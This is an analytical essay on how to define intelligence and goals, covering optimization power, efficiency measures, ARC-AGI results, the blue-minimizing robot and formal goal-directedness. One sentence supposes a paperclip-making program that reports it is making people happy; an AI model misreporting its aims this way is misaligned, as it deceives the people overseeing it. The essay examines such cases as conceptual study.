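The ratio gives strange results, though, even for random search, the simplest kind. Random search needs about 1,000 tries on average to reach a 10-bit target and about a million to reach a 20-bit one, which works out to one bit per 100 tries and one bit per 50,000 tries. The same method therefore appears 500 times more intelligent on the easier target. A cleverer program that reached the 20-bit target in 10,000 tries, a hundred times faster than chance, would get one bit per 500 tries, which is still a worse ratio than random search gets on the 10-bit target.

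This happens because we are dividing a logarithm, the bits, by a plain count of tries. We can avoid it by subtracting the logarithm of the tries from the bits instead. Random search then scores about zero on both targets, and the cleverer program scores 20 minus 13.3, or 6.7 bits. Chis-Ciure and Levin's measure for living things does much the same with base-10 logarithms. But subtraction works this neatly only because the number of tries is the only resource and we know how long a random search would take.

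In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky himself calls dividing optimization by resources "a very naive method" and admits that it is "handwaving", a way of telling people to pay attention to the resources a system uses. He compares a mind that achieves 40 bits of optimization using a trillion calculations with one that achieves 80 bits using two trillion. Both achieve the same number of bits per calculation, but he thinks the second is probably better designed, because it hit a target about a trillion times smaller with only twice as much computation. A commenter added that we don't know how either mind would perform with the other's resources, and that making good use of extra resources may be part of what we want to measure.

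Yudkowsky therefore suggested that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one system ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. This would leave some pairs unranked, for example if one program does better with a second to think and the other does better with a week.

Even saying that two systems have the same resources requires adding up different kinds of things. Yudkowsky asks how much resource he has used if he writes a unique essay by drawing on a thousand unique memories. Economists can add unlike things by using market prices, but he thinks this leaves the valuing to hedge funds, and that a society with stupid hedge funds will get stupid valuations. We can't infer the values from the system's own choices either. If a mind would give up two units of processing power for one unit of memory, memory may really be worth twice as much, or the mind may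 be bad at using its processor.

Hanson had prompted these admissions by telling Yudkowsky that dividing by resources "really won't do". He wanted a production function, which economists use to describe how output on a task depends on inputs and features. IQ is one such feature of human brains, and researchers have studied how people's output varies with it when the other inputs stay within a normal range. Hanson thought even this was hard and did not see how to extend it to arbitrary systems, where one must first decide which inputs and features count as the system's intelligence.

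A chess program plays better when moved to a computer twice as fast. It has become more intelligent if the computer's speed counts as part of the system, but not if speed counts as a resource. Muehlhauser's example seems clear because his bank account is obviously not part of his mind. For a machine, somebody has to decide what counts as a resource before calculating the ratio. Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that production functions involve division too, since economists use them to calculate the extra output per unit of extra input. That may be so, but it doesn't help us decide what is an input and what is intelligence.

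### Whether efficiency belongs in the definition

Legg and Hutter had considered adding a limit on resources to their own definition and rejected it as "either superfluous, or wrong". If limited computing power is an unavoidable fact about the world, every real system already works under it and the definition needn't mention it. If it isn't, and somebody discovers a vastly more powerful way to compute, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines are intelligent. They also imagine a rat that can learn and solve problems as well as a human. We wouldn't call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. A commenter on Yudkowsky's proposal compared a supercomputer that thinks at third-grade level with a phone that thinks at second-grade level using a thousandth of the resources. Most people would say the supercomputer is more intelligent and the phone more efficient.

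Yudkowsky wanted the condition because natural selection would otherwise look as intelligent as human engineers. He thought that engineers given 3.85 billion years and 10<sup>44</sup> experiments would produce things far superior to anything in biology. But Legg and Hutter's measure may keep evolution's score down without dividing by the resources used. They note that it reflects how quickly an agent learns from experience, though not how much computing the agent does. An agent that needs millions of failures before it finds a good action will miss most of the reward in any environment where the reward is available only for a limited time.

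Another commenter wrote that there is already "plenty of space to include any efficiency criteria in the function being optimised". If I want to reach the airport by nine with half a tank of fuel left, a driver who wastes time and fuel has failed to give me what I want. The goal already includes time and fuel, so there are no separate resources left to divide by. A reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* went further, arguing that something is a resource only if it could serve several goals and using it for one makes it unavailable for the others. By that definition, asking how efficiently an agent pursues everything it ultimately cares about makes no sense, because the agent has no other use for anything it saves.

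This objection works well when we know the system's goals and they include some use for the resources saved. It works less well for evolution, which doesn't rank outcomes by how many trials they took. To call evolution wasteful, we have to bring in our own view of what those trials were worth, and the ratio makes that view explicit.

The dispute matters less to Bensinger's argument than it might seem. A machine that could outmanoeuvre humanity would be dangerous even if it used a whole country's electricity to do so, and Yudkowsky says that anyone interested in raw impact can speak of optimization power directly. In practice, a dangerous machine would also have to be fairly efficient, because a random search for a 100-bit target would take about 10<sup>30</sup> tries. One could then treat efficiency, like modelling, as a practical necessity and leave it out of the definition of intelligence.

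### Efficient learning and the cost of a test

The philosopher Toby Ord asked Yudkowsky for a worked example and offered two problems. In the first, a program has to output ten million binary digits in which no two neighbours are different. Only two sequences qualify, all ones and all zeros, so either is worth 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the ten million digits have to form a music file that sounds nice. Millions of times more sequences qualify, so a solution is worth fewer bits, yet writing a good song seems to take much more intelligence. Dividing by the resources used favours the first problem even more, since a few lines of code can solve it almost instantly.

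Yudkowsky answered that the first problem looks easy because the reader can see a short program that solves it, and has invented that program without noticing. If we could only try sequences at random and learn whether each one was acceptable, the first problem would be the harder of the two. He added that it is more natural to speak of optimization when a system performs well on several problems. The few lines of code do not meet that condition at all.

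Chollet argues that developers can give a system any level of skill at a task they know in advance, either by building in knowledge or by supplying unlimited training data. He therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", meaning how much skill a system gains, over some range of tasks, from a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience. By this definition, if two systems start with similar knowledge and practise new tasks for a similar time, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

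His formal version separates the learner from what it produces. The "intelligent system" trains on examples of a task and generates a "skill program", which then operates alone in new situations. When engineers train a neural network to play a game, the training procedure is the intelligent system and the finished network is the skill program. By this standard, Deep Blue's chess playing is a skill, and most of the intelligence belonged to the people at IBM who built it.

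Chollet also takes into account how far the new situations differ from the practice. He measures this by the task's generalization difficulty:

$$GD = \frac{H(\text{Sol} \mid \text{TrainSol})}{H(\text{Sol})}$$

Sol is the shortest program that performs well enough in the new situations, and TrainSol is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples. $H(\text{Sol})$ is the length of Sol, and the numerator is the length of the shortest program that can produce Sol from TrainSol. If Sol is 1,000 bits long and the shortest program that produces it from TrainSol is 200 bits long, the difficulty is 0.2. If TrainSol already performs well enough in the new situations, the difficulty is zero, and success there is little evidence of intelligence.

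Chollet and Yudkowsky both define intelligence as a kind of efficiency, but they count different resources. A system that learns a new game in three attempts but uses an enormous amount of electricity is efficient by Chollet's definition and inefficient by Yudkowsky's ratio. Chollet says he is offering a definition that researchers can build tests on, not the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, takes a similar position. One speaker doubts that efficient skill acquisition covers everything people mean by intelligence, but finds it hard to deny that it is one form of intelligence.

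ARC Prize, which runs the tests that grew out of Chollet's work, now reports two kinds of resource use. It charts each AI system's score against its cost per task. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says that true intelligence means solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources". The newest test, ARC-AGI-3, has systems play unfamiliar interactive games, and ARC Prize also compares the number of actions they take with the number that people need.

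Measuring efficiency by actions and by money can give very different impressions of the same system. In September 2026, ARC Prize published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. R&D World reported that, in a run with OpenAI's software for managing the model's context, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed, and on average about half as many. That run cost $18,817, and one without the software cost $26,098. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people even when they solved a game, but found that once the best models have worked out how a game operates, they generally play it about as efficiently as humans do.

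ARC Prize's chart shows score and cost separately instead of dividing one by the other. A system that scores higher for less money is clearly ahead, but when one system scores higher and the other is cheaper, the reader has to decide which matters more. This is close to the partial ordering that Yudkowsky thought he might have to accept. Because the costs are in dollars, the chart relies on market prices to add up different kinds of resources, and a system's position can change because computing has become cheaper. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, an outside team's system that scored 100% on the public demonstration games of ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026 for $2,986. The cost of a test run excludes what developers spent on training the underlying model. That training gave the model most of its knowledge and experience, which Chollet's definition requires taking into account.

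## Goals defined by the outcomes a system produces

Bensinger also defines a system's goals as the circumstances that occur more often when the system is around. By this definition, a program that turns everything within reach into paperclips has the goal of making paperclips, even if it reports that it is making people happy.

Bensinger used this definition to answer Kruel's suggestion that an AI with a vague or incoherent goal might not work at all. He replied that he had no idea what an incoherent goal could be. He called a goal that can't get a system to do anything "decor". If a goal does get the system to act, he argued, it leads to some outcome, which can't contradict itself however complicated it is. He thought the relevant question was whether failing to make a powerful optimization process Friendly would also reliably stop it from optimizing for anything else.

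A machine with muddled code will produce some outcome, but that outcome might be an error message, which would support Kruel's argument. Bensinger's argument also depends on muddled code often steering strongly towards something, and defining goals by outcomes doesn't establish that.

### Everything red and everything blue

Dave tried to describe an incoherent goal. A system with the goal "everything is painted red" buys paint, hires painters and invents better ways to spread paint. A system could pursue "everything is painted blue" in the same way. But Dave wasn't sure what a system would do if its goal joined the two with "and". Bensinger answered that a goal has to be an event that something could bring about, so the combined sentence may not be a goal, any more than "2+2=5" is.

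Another commenter thought this was too simple, because a goal should at least be a way of comparing possible events. Suppose the machine has a wall of ten tiles to paint. If its code gives credit only when every tile is both entirely red and entirely blue, every possible wall scores zero, so the score gives no basis for choosing between them. If the code gives one point for each red tile and one for each blue tile, any fully painted wall scores ten, so the machine paints. A programmer might also write one routine for red and another for blue, and each would paint over the other's work until the paint ran out.

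A programmer could produce any of these designs while trying to turn Dave's sentence into code. The machine that requires both colours at once would support Kruel's argument. The one with competing routines would use up all the paint it could get, although nobody could coherently explain its purpose. Whether an incoherent instruction leaves a machine idle therefore depends on how the programmer implements it.

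### The blue-minimizing robot

Bensinger and Dave both knew an older example from *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, a 2011 LessWrong post by Scott Alexander, who then wrote as Yvain. A robot with a camera and a laser rolls forward, sweeps the camera around, and fires the laser wherever the blue value in the image passes a threshold. Anyone watching would conclude that the robot's purpose is to eliminate blue objects.

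Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a blue hologram. The robot ignores the projector and shoots at the hologram, without effect, every time it enters. If somebody fits the robot with a lens that inverts colours, it starts shooting at yellow things and doesn't try to remove the lens. Alexander imagines adding a module with human-level intelligence that understands holograms and lenses perfectly. The robot would behave as before, because its code makes it fire at whatever registers as blue.

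One could still attribute a goal to the robot by making the goal more complicated, for example "minimize whatever looks blue through the current lens, except holograms". Alexander compares this to overfitting, which means bending a curve through every data point in a way that doesn't help predict the next one. He concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". It has no goal, though its builders may have had one, such as shooting terrorists in blue uniforms.

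Bensinger said we could treat the robot as a rational agent with stable but very complicated preferences, or say that its preferences change and are partly encoded in the lens. He didn't think there had to be a fact about which description is right. He said preferences are useful theoretical constructs, like a system's centre of gravity. (A ring's centre of gravity is in the empty space in the middle, so it isn't a physical part of the ring.) He thought it was more useful to speak of a superintelligence's goals than of this robot's only because a superintelligence responds to changes around it in a vastly more complicated way.

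In a comment on Alexander's post, Wei Dai proposed a second robot that behaves the same way for a different reason. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and assigns negative utility to blue cells. He asked what this robot wants, given that the world isn't a grid of coloured cells. One commenter guessed that it wants to take whatever action minimizes blue cells according to its current model, which probably matches no coherent utility function over the real world.

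As long as the two robots behave alike, they produce the same outcomes and so have the same goals by Bensinger's definition. But if someone corrected the grid robot's model so that it predicted no change from shooting a hologram, the robot would presumably not shoot. Alexander's robot would keep shooting no matter how much information its intelligent module had.

### Two painters and a button

Dave built a similar case to test Bensinger's view. Two systems, $S_1$ and $S_2$, both paint everything blue, which maximizes the number of things that look blue to human observers. Then somebody adds a button that alters all human brains so that everything looks blue. $S_1$ presses the button and stops painting, while $S_2$ ignores it and keeps painting. Dave supposed that the pattern holds across many other changes, so that $S_1$ always does whatever makes the most things look blue to people, and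 $S_2$ always paints.

Dave was content to say that $S_2$ simply paints things blue, and that he had no idea whether it had a goal. He found it much harder to deny that $S_1$ had one, because it kept changing its actions to reach the same result. He was more willing to take Daniel Dennett's intentional stance towards $S_1$, which means predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and goals. He suspected that Bensinger couldn't draw this distinction, and would have to say that $S_1$ first had the goal of painting and then the goal of pressing a button.

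Bensinger denied this, arguing that painting and pressing are means and that the end they serve hasn't changed. He would credit $S_1$ with two unrelated sets of goals only if no simple end explained the switch. So he and Dave agreed on how to describe $S_1$, but not on what the description referred to. Dave considers a goal to be an internal state of the system, and treats the system's effects on the world as evidence of that state. People can be mistaken about the state, and it can exist even if the effects never occur. Bensinger treats talk of goals as shorthand for the effects one should expect.

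Bensinger and Dave tried once more with an AI that might have the goal of surrounding the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a vast shell that collects its energy. Bensinger said we could equally describe its goal as "if there is a Sun, surround it". He didn't think it important to choose between the descriptions, because every situation we care about contains the Sun. Dave proposed putting the AI somewhere with no Sun to see whether it tries to make one. What it does there can't depend on how anybody chose to model it. Dave complained that Bensinger kept passing over the question of what a system would do in various situations, and the exchange ended there.

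Bensinger's reply to another commenter mostly answers him. Bensinger agreed that preferences aren't reducible to actual behaviour, and called them dispositions to behave. On his account, a system prefers an event Z if, on average across the environments it could have been put in, the future would contain more Z the more influence the system's distinctive features had. If we include an environment without a Sun, the two descriptions of the AI make different predictions, and at most one of them is right. But the modeller still has to choose which environments to include.

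In the painter example, blue walls, blue appearances and empty paint cans all become more common around $S_1$ without the button, but only the blue appearances do with it. A wider range of circumstances therefore also helps to separate a system's goals from its by-products.

### The map and the mechanism

Earlier in the exchange, Dave had raised an objection about systems that keep their own goals stable. He granted that a system's representation of its goals can differ from the mechanisms that make it pursue them, and said this was true of him. But he argued that some systems can notice that a change in their state would make their goals drift, and correct it, which requires altering the mechanism until it fits the representation. He concluded that such a system must contain a mechanism that consistently matches its representation.

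Bensinger accepted that a superintelligence would have a map of its own preferences, since it needs to know them to avoid changing them by accident. But he distinguished this map from the preferences themselves, which may be a complicated causal process that oscillates over time or depends on something in the AI's surroundings. There may be no sharp line between the part of the machine that holds its preferences and the rest, or several parts may fit that description equally well.

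He is right that a system's map of its own goal can be wrong, but if the system uses that map to repair itself, the map also affects what it does. Suppose a factory program makes paperclips, and every night it checks and corrects its own code against a file describing its purpose. If the file mistakenly lists staples, the program makes paperclips until the first check and staples afterward. In the long run, the system tends to produce whatever the file describes. One can still call that outcome the goal, as Bensinger does, but predicting it requires reading the file.

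In his larger argument, Bensinger warns that a mistake in a seed AI's criteria will persist. That is a claim about something inside the machine, and we can't tell from the outcomes the seed produces today whether its successors will produce them too.

Another commenter gave the example of an AI programmed to pursue a goal that is stored in encrypted form. At first the AI only works on the decryption, so its behaviour doesn't reveal the goal, although the encrypted text may predict the AI's long-term effects better than anything else in the design. If the encryption is strong enough, the AI never gets past this stage.

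Bensinger said that a preference shouldn't count as one if it is encrypted well enough, because any lump of matter could be the encrypted preference of a machine with the right key. If one AI had a copy of *The Wind in the Willows* where its siblings had a preference module, he saw no reason to say it preferred what was in the book. This seems right if the AI can never decrypt the goal. But if it will decrypt the goal in ten years, defining its goal by the outcomes it produces gives the right answer only if one looks more than ten years ahead.

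### Irrationality as odd preference

Bensinger saw a drawback to his definition. If goals are whatever a system tends to bring about, a system can't really fail to pursue them, and any apparent evidence of irrationality could equally be evidence that its preferences are more complicated than we had thought. His example was an AI that alternates between making and destroying paperclips depending on the day of the week. He wrote that this AI has "crazy core preferences" and is not a sane mind trapped by crazy constraints.

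People usually distinguish between what someone wants and what they do. If a woman resolves every morning to give up smoking and smokes every evening, her friends say that she wants to stop and keeps failing. Judged by her behaviour, she prefers not to smoke in the morning and prefers to smoke at night. Bensinger called preferences judged by behaviour R-preferences, after rational choice theory. He called the desires a person feels, or would feel after enough reflection, I-preferences, after the ideal self. He said his own R-preferences were so convoluted that they were consistent only if they included times.

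He thought felt desires matter for humans because we value people's conscious desires and want their behaviour to fit those desires better. With a machine that isn't a person, he cared only about what it does to the world. Dave answered that he had never been talking about felt desires. One can ask what internal state drives a machine without supposing that it feels anything.

Even if we care only about effects, we sometimes need to know whether a system is bad at one thing or good at another. Two chess programs might both lose every game, one because it searches for winning moves but can't find them, and the other because it searches for ways to lose. On a much faster computer, the first program would start to win, while the second would lose more quickly. Bensinger's appeal to other environments doesn't obviously cover this case, because a faster computer changes the system, not just its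 surroundings. A seed AI is expected to improve its own abilities, which is the kind of change he was worried about.

Alexander later objected to a similar way of inferring purposes from results, expressed in the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does". In *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, he discusses readers who defended the slogan as a useful hint. They argued that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, it may be succeeding at a hidden one. Alexander agrees that people should consider this, but complains that the slogan presents it as the only explanation, when sometimes a system fails because its task is hard.

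### Every behaviour maximizes something

If odd behaviour always counts as evidence of odd preferences, then perhaps every behaviour fits some set of preferences. Roko and Shane Legg had already discussed this problem in 2008, in the comments on *My Naturalistic Awakening*, where Legg supplied a utility function that rewards Roko's program just for alternating between A and B.

The same trick works for any system whose behaviour is fully determined by what has happened so far. Call its way of behaving $\pi$, and let $h$ be a complete history of everything the system meets and does. Then define

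$$U_\pi(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is what } \pi \text{ would do at that point} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The system always scores 1, the maximum, so Alexander's robot is a perfect maximizer even when it shoots at holograms. So is somebody who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a cherry, and a third to get the apple back. These choices seem to show inconsistent preferences, but they are optimal under a function that gives 1 to this sequence of swaps.

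Another commenter wrote out a more detailed function for Roko's program. It takes the outputs in pairs and gives 2 points for B followed by A, 1 point if only one of the letters is in place, and 0 otherwise. But Roko's program starts with A, so if the pairs begin at its first output, it scores 0. Swapping the letters in the formula would give it the highest score. The mistake shows that such a function explains little, since its author has to look at the behaviour first and then copy it down correctly.

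When Roko fell back on functions that score only states of the universe, a commenter named Carl asked who had ever proposed such a restriction. He said that someone who values pleasure can't score a snapshot, because pleasure takes time. Legg added that any textbook on reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from rewards, defines utility over histories. They seem right that the restriction is too strict. A driver may want to reach the airport without breaking the speed limit, and a snapshot of him at the terminal doesn't show whether he did. So the definition must allow functions over histories and find another way to exclude those that merely copy the system's behaviour.

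### What makes talk of goals informative

Bensinger's answer was Yudkowsky's test of whether the supposed preferences shorten the description of what happens. Suppose we watch a system in twenty situations, with four possible actions in each. Naming one action out of four takes 2 bits, so listing everything it does takes 40. If we can state a goal in 15 bits and work out all twenty actions from it, we save 25. The function $U_\pi$ saves nothing, because it contains the whole list. (The exact figures depend on the language we use, as they do in Legg and Hutter's measure.)

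Yudkowsky added that we should describe a system as having goals only if no better description leaves them out. If a coin always comes up heads, saying that it wants to adds nothing. Describing a system by its goals is useful when we can disturb it enough that our predictions of its steps fail, but our prediction of where it will end up still holds. He accepted that this depends on the observer, since a sufficiently powerful mind could predict people from the workings of their brains and might never need to mention what they want.

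The philosopher Jonathan Bennett reached a similar condition from the study of minds. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, he asks why we shouldn't always prefer chemical explanations of behaviour, which rest on wider principles and in theory allow more precision. His answer is the unity thesis, which says that an explanation by thoughts and wants is right only if no single mechanism accounts for the behaviour it covers. When we learn that a single mechanism was responsible, we say "Oh, so that's all it was!" and stop talking about wants. Alexander's robot fails this test because one rule about blue pixels explains every shot. $S_1$ is a better candidate because painting a wall and pressing a button have little in common except their result.

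Recent papers have turned these ideas into mathematics. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) pairs an environment with a success signal that may occur at each step. If a system's behaviour maximises the chance that the signal occurs at least once, an observer may attribute to the system the goal of making it occur, along with the belief that the world works as the environment describes. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) shows that beliefs attributed in this way change with experience according to Bayes' rule for updating probabilities. But several attributions can fit the same system, and some are trivial. For example, if the signal occurs whatever the system does, every behaviour is optimal.

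This approach also cannot account for a system that pursues a goal badly. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) addresses this by measuring how well a utility function predicts behaviour, allowing for any level of competence. For example, if a mouse reaches a fork with cheese on one side, a random guess about its choice is right half the time. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best prediction based on the cheese gains 1 bit over the random guess. If it goes to the cheese three times out of four, the gain is about 0.19 bits.

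A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 1 bit, because its choices are just as unlikely to be accidental. The paper mentions that one might prefer to give such behaviour a negative score. The measure also doesn't rule out $U_\pi$, since a function that copies the behaviour predicts it perfectly, so somebody still has to decide in advance which utility functions are allowed. If the cheese is always on the right, a mouse that always turns right gets the maximum score, so the experimenter has to move the cheese.

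*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies a language model that has to reach a target square on a grid. The researchers compared its moves with the best possible ones while varying the size of the grid, the obstacles and the goals. They then examined the model's internal states and found a rough map of its position and the target's. Its moves broadly agreed with this map. They conclude that researchers need to examine the inside of such systems as well as their behaviour.

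The finding gives Dave some support, because it shows that a machine can hold internal states that bear on its goals and that researchers can partly read them. But a map that marks the target doesn't show that reaching it is the model's goal, because a system built to avoid that square would also need to represent its location.

The most useful restriction for predicting what an AI will do may be that the goal attributed to it must also fit its behavior in new situations. In the discussion of *grokking the intentional stance*, a LessWrong post, one participant grants that treating a system as having goals isn't enough to show that it is dangerous, and that one must also explain how the system's mechanics make a goal-based model of it generalize to new situations. Alexander's robot looks like a blue-minimizer until it enters the room with the projector, where that model no longer predicts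 its behavior.

Restricting the definition this way changes Bensinger's answer to Kruel. If a goal is any outcome that a system tends to produce, a badly specified AI certainly has goals, but they could be as harmless as displaying an error message. If a goal must let us predict what the AI will do in many new circumstances, the definition no longer guarantees that a badly specified AI has any, though one that did would be much more alarming.

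## Whether the definition is too loose

If any outcome that a system tends to produce counts as a goal, then volcanoes and protons have goals too, as Dave pointed out early in his exchange with Bensinger. Fields buried in ash are more common near volcanoes than elsewhere, so burying fields would count as a volcano's goal. Dave later said the same of earthquakes, and he thought it made no sense to say that any of these things have goals.

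Bensinger accepted that one can treat earthquakes, thunderstorms and even single particles as having preferences, but he thought this was seldom useful, because an equally simple explanation also shows the physical mechanism. He proposed saying that a thing "wants" an outcome only if we can predict that it will produce the outcome but it is too complicated for us to see easily how. Evolution meets both conditions, even though it is as mindless as an earthquake.

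Dave agreed that people speak this way, but he noticed that "easily" and "too complicated" are vague. A thunderstorm is in one sense too complicated for him, because he can't predict what it will do. In another sense it seems simple, and he can describe its effects without mentioning wants, which he can't do for a person.

The complaint could apply to either of Bensinger's two definitions. His final wording defines goals as the circumstances that occur more often when "a given intelligence" is around, so a volcano has goals only if it is an intelligence. The definition of intelligence then has to exclude volcanoes. A volcano turns a variety of circumstances, such as orchards and villages, into ash fields, but an ash field is not a very specific or complex result, and lava blocked by a wall doesn't search for another route to the village. A proton doesn't qualify either, because it does the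 same few things everywhere.

Bensinger never says how wide the variety must be, or how specific and complex the events, so strictly, a volcano has a very small amount of intelligence rather than none. One reader of Yudkowsky's chess example accepted this kind of result. He compared optimization to weight, which everything has to some degree, and said that a pebble doesn't optimize much of anything. Another reader replied that some things in our universe have no mass, and that it is clearer to say a thing with zero optimization power isn't an optimization process.

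Placing pebbles at the bottom of a scale of intelligence doesn't weaken Bensinger's argument unless someone draws conclusions about the top of the scale from facts about the bottom. A thermostat may have a trace of intelligence and is easy to build, but that doesn't mean a superintelligence would be easy to build.

### Pinball, thermostats and bottle caps

Things that reliably produce one narrow outcome are a harder case for the definition than volcanoes. Yudkowsky took it as a sign of Kasparov's intelligence that we can predict the result of his game without predicting his moves. A reader responded, "Is gravity really such a genius?" He said that nobody can calculate a pinball's path off all the bumpers, but everybody knows it will end up in the hole in the middle.

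Others replied that water never flows a little way uphill in order to run a long way down afterwards, whereas a chess player will give up a queen to win. One of them thought the difference lay in what we need to know to predict the outcome. If we know the odds of the ball bouncing left or right at each bumper, we can work out that it will reach the bottom, but to predict Kasparov's result we also have to know that he is trying to win. Strictly speaking, a table of the odds of every move he might make in every position would also be enough, but it would be unimaginably longer than a statement of his goal.

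A thermostat is a harder case for the definition than a pinball because it corrects for disturbances. Another reader observed that if he sets his thermostat to 20°C, he can predict the temperature of the room indefinitely, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. He thought the same was true of Kasparov's game and the drive to the airport, and he found none of this strange, since all control systems work this way. He seems right that a thermostat passes Yudkowsky's test of a predictable end reached by unpredictable steps. Bensinger can exclude it only by insisting on variety and complexity, which a thermostat lacks because it copes with few kinds of disturbance and its result is a single temperature.

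Daniel Filan described two more cases in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018). He was attacking definitions like Bensinger's definition of goals, on which a system optimizes for something if there is much more of it than there would be if the system didn't exist or behaved at random. Water in a bottle would evaporate or spill without the cap, so on such a definition the cap has the goal of keeping the water in. Filan thinks this is wrong, and that the cap is a rigid object made by somebody who had that goal.

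His second case is his own liver. If it stopped working, he would die and his bank balance would fall. Given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would make him much richer. Under the definition, his liver is therefore optimizing his bank balance, which seems absurd.

Commenters tried to fix the definition. One pointed out that the cap and the liver are both products of real optimizers, human designers and evolution, and suggested calling them "downstream" from an optimizer. Filan replied that this might make the earth's crust downstream from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns. Another commenter suggested that the liver affects the bank balance only through its effect on health, so health is the better candidate for its goal. A third imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms and the goal of staying on its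 bottle, which people could not get off. An ordinary cap stays on only in a narrow range of circumstances, and the commenter thought this separated it from a real optimizer. His answer is close to Bensinger's "wide variety of circumstances".

Comparing the world with and without a system can also exclude systems that should count as optimizers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan borrows a kind of thought experiment that philosophers use against the principle that people are responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. In a typical version, Alice decides to kill Bob. Somebody else would have forced her to do it if she had decided against it, but never has to step in. The same problem arises for optimization if the friend driving to the airport has a second driver in the back, ready to take over if he gives up. The passenger will catch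 his flight either way, so arriving is no more likely with the first driver than without him, even though he steers towards the airport the whole time.

### Whether modelling belongs in the definition

Another of Filan's commenters proposed that an optimizer needs some awareness of a system's state, at least two ways of acting on the system, and a connection between that awareness and its actions that tends to raise some score. By this test, the bottle cap is not an optimizer, because it senses nothing and can do only one thing. The liver does not optimize the bank balance, because it senses the blood but not the balance.

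This proposal depends on what is inside the system, which Bensinger had left out of his definition. But he later suggested dropping the word "goal" and talking instead about the events that tend to follow from a process that models its environment and directs the future. That wording excludes a volcano because a volcano doesn't model its environment.

When Dave questioned this, Bensinger replied that modelling is a practical necessity for high intelligence, not part of its definition. Dave found that plausible, but thought it equally plausible that a system will pursue its goal more consistently if it represents that goal explicitly. Since Bensinger treated explicit representation as irrelevant to whether a system has a goal, Dave asked why modelling, also an optional improvement, wasn't irrelevant in the same way.

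Bensinger said that he had been trying to show what would let a seed AI start improving itself, and that a general ability to model things takes a system a long way towards superintelligence. This explains his interest in modelling but doesn't answer Dave's question. He could have said that he treats the two alike, because neither is part of the definition and both may help a real machine satisfy it. That would be consistent, but he could then no longer use modelling to exclude volcanoes from the definition.

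Evolution looks like a counterexample to the claim that high intelligence requires modelling. It has produced very unlikely things in oceans, deserts and caves without predicting anything. Bensinger might answer that genomes carry a record of past environments, or that evolution needs millions of trials to succeed. The second answer is better, but it means that modelling is required only for steering efficiently.

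*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) argues mathematically for something like his claim. It describes a procedure for recovering facts about an environment using only an agent's utility function and the best policy the agent would adopt under each of many changes to the environment. The procedure finds two changes that call for different decisions, mixes them in varying proportions, and looks for the proportion at which the agent switches from one decision to the other.

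Suppose a mouse must go left or right for cheese, and on an ordinary day the cheese is on the left with some probability $p$ that the experimenter doesn't know. The experimenter tells the mouse that today is an ordinary day with probability $q$, and that otherwise the cheese is on the right. Going left succeeds with probability $qp$ and going right with probability $1 - qp$, so a mouse that always chooses the better side switches when $qp$ is one half. If it switches at $q = 0.625$, then $p$ must be 0.8, and the mouse must somehow have that figure built into it to switch at the right place.

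In this setting, a system that does well under enough changes must contain the information that a model of its surroundings would hold, even if nobody built one in. That supports Bensinger's decision to leave modelling out of the definition, because requiring good results in varied circumstances would already imply it. But the result concerns agents that learn what has changed and then choose well, so it doesn't apply to evolution or to a thermostat. The information also doesn't have to be stored in a separate part of the system that an engineer could find and read.

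### The message-length test

Yudkowsky gives a more exact test for when to speak of a system's goals, which is whether doing so shortens the description of what happens. He took it from the minimum message length principle, a version of Occam's razor. A message that describes a system by its goal has to include the goal, how powerful the system is, and the details that these leave open.

Suppose a system acts on thirty occasions, each with 1,024 equally likely outcomes. Naming one outcome takes 10 bits, so listing all thirty takes 300. Suppose also that 50 bits are enough to state a target that contains only four of the 1,024 outcomes on each occasion, and that the system hits it every time. Naming one of the four takes 2 bits, so the outcomes can be described with 50 bits for the target and 60 to identify which of the four occurred each time. That makes 110 bits in all, a saving of 190.

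Each success saves 8 bits, which is also the optimization power it shows. By the seventh success, the total saved exceeds the 50 bits needed to state the target. A much weaker system, whose target covers half of the outcomes, would save only 1 bit each time, so we would have to see it succeed 51 times before it was worth calling an optimizer.

Yudkowsky also considers thirty coin flips that produce a random-looking string, and supposes that a mind wanted exactly that string. Listing the results takes 30 bits. Stating the string as the mind's target also takes 30 bits and leaves no details to fill in. Supposing a mind therefore makes the message slightly longer, because it must also state that the mind exists. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky describes this as bookkeeping. Some of the evidence is needed to establish that an optimizer exists, some to establish its target and some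 to establish its power, and the theory gains support only if there is evidence left over.

Hanson objected that any behaviour fits some preferences, and asked for a prior narrow enough to limit which preferences we consider before looking at the evidence. Yudkowsky answered with this test under *Optimization*, saying that it is enough to expect preferences to stay stable for longer than it takes to make several observations, and that this would work even for aliens. In the example with thirty occasions, the 50 bits are worth using only because the target stays the same. If it changed every time, we would have to state thirty targets.

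We may not even need to know the final goal to infer a designer. Yudkowsky imagines finding alien machinery whose cables carry large currents and turn out to be flexible high-temperature superconductors. They carry electricity so well that we could infer that they were designed without knowing what the electricity was for.

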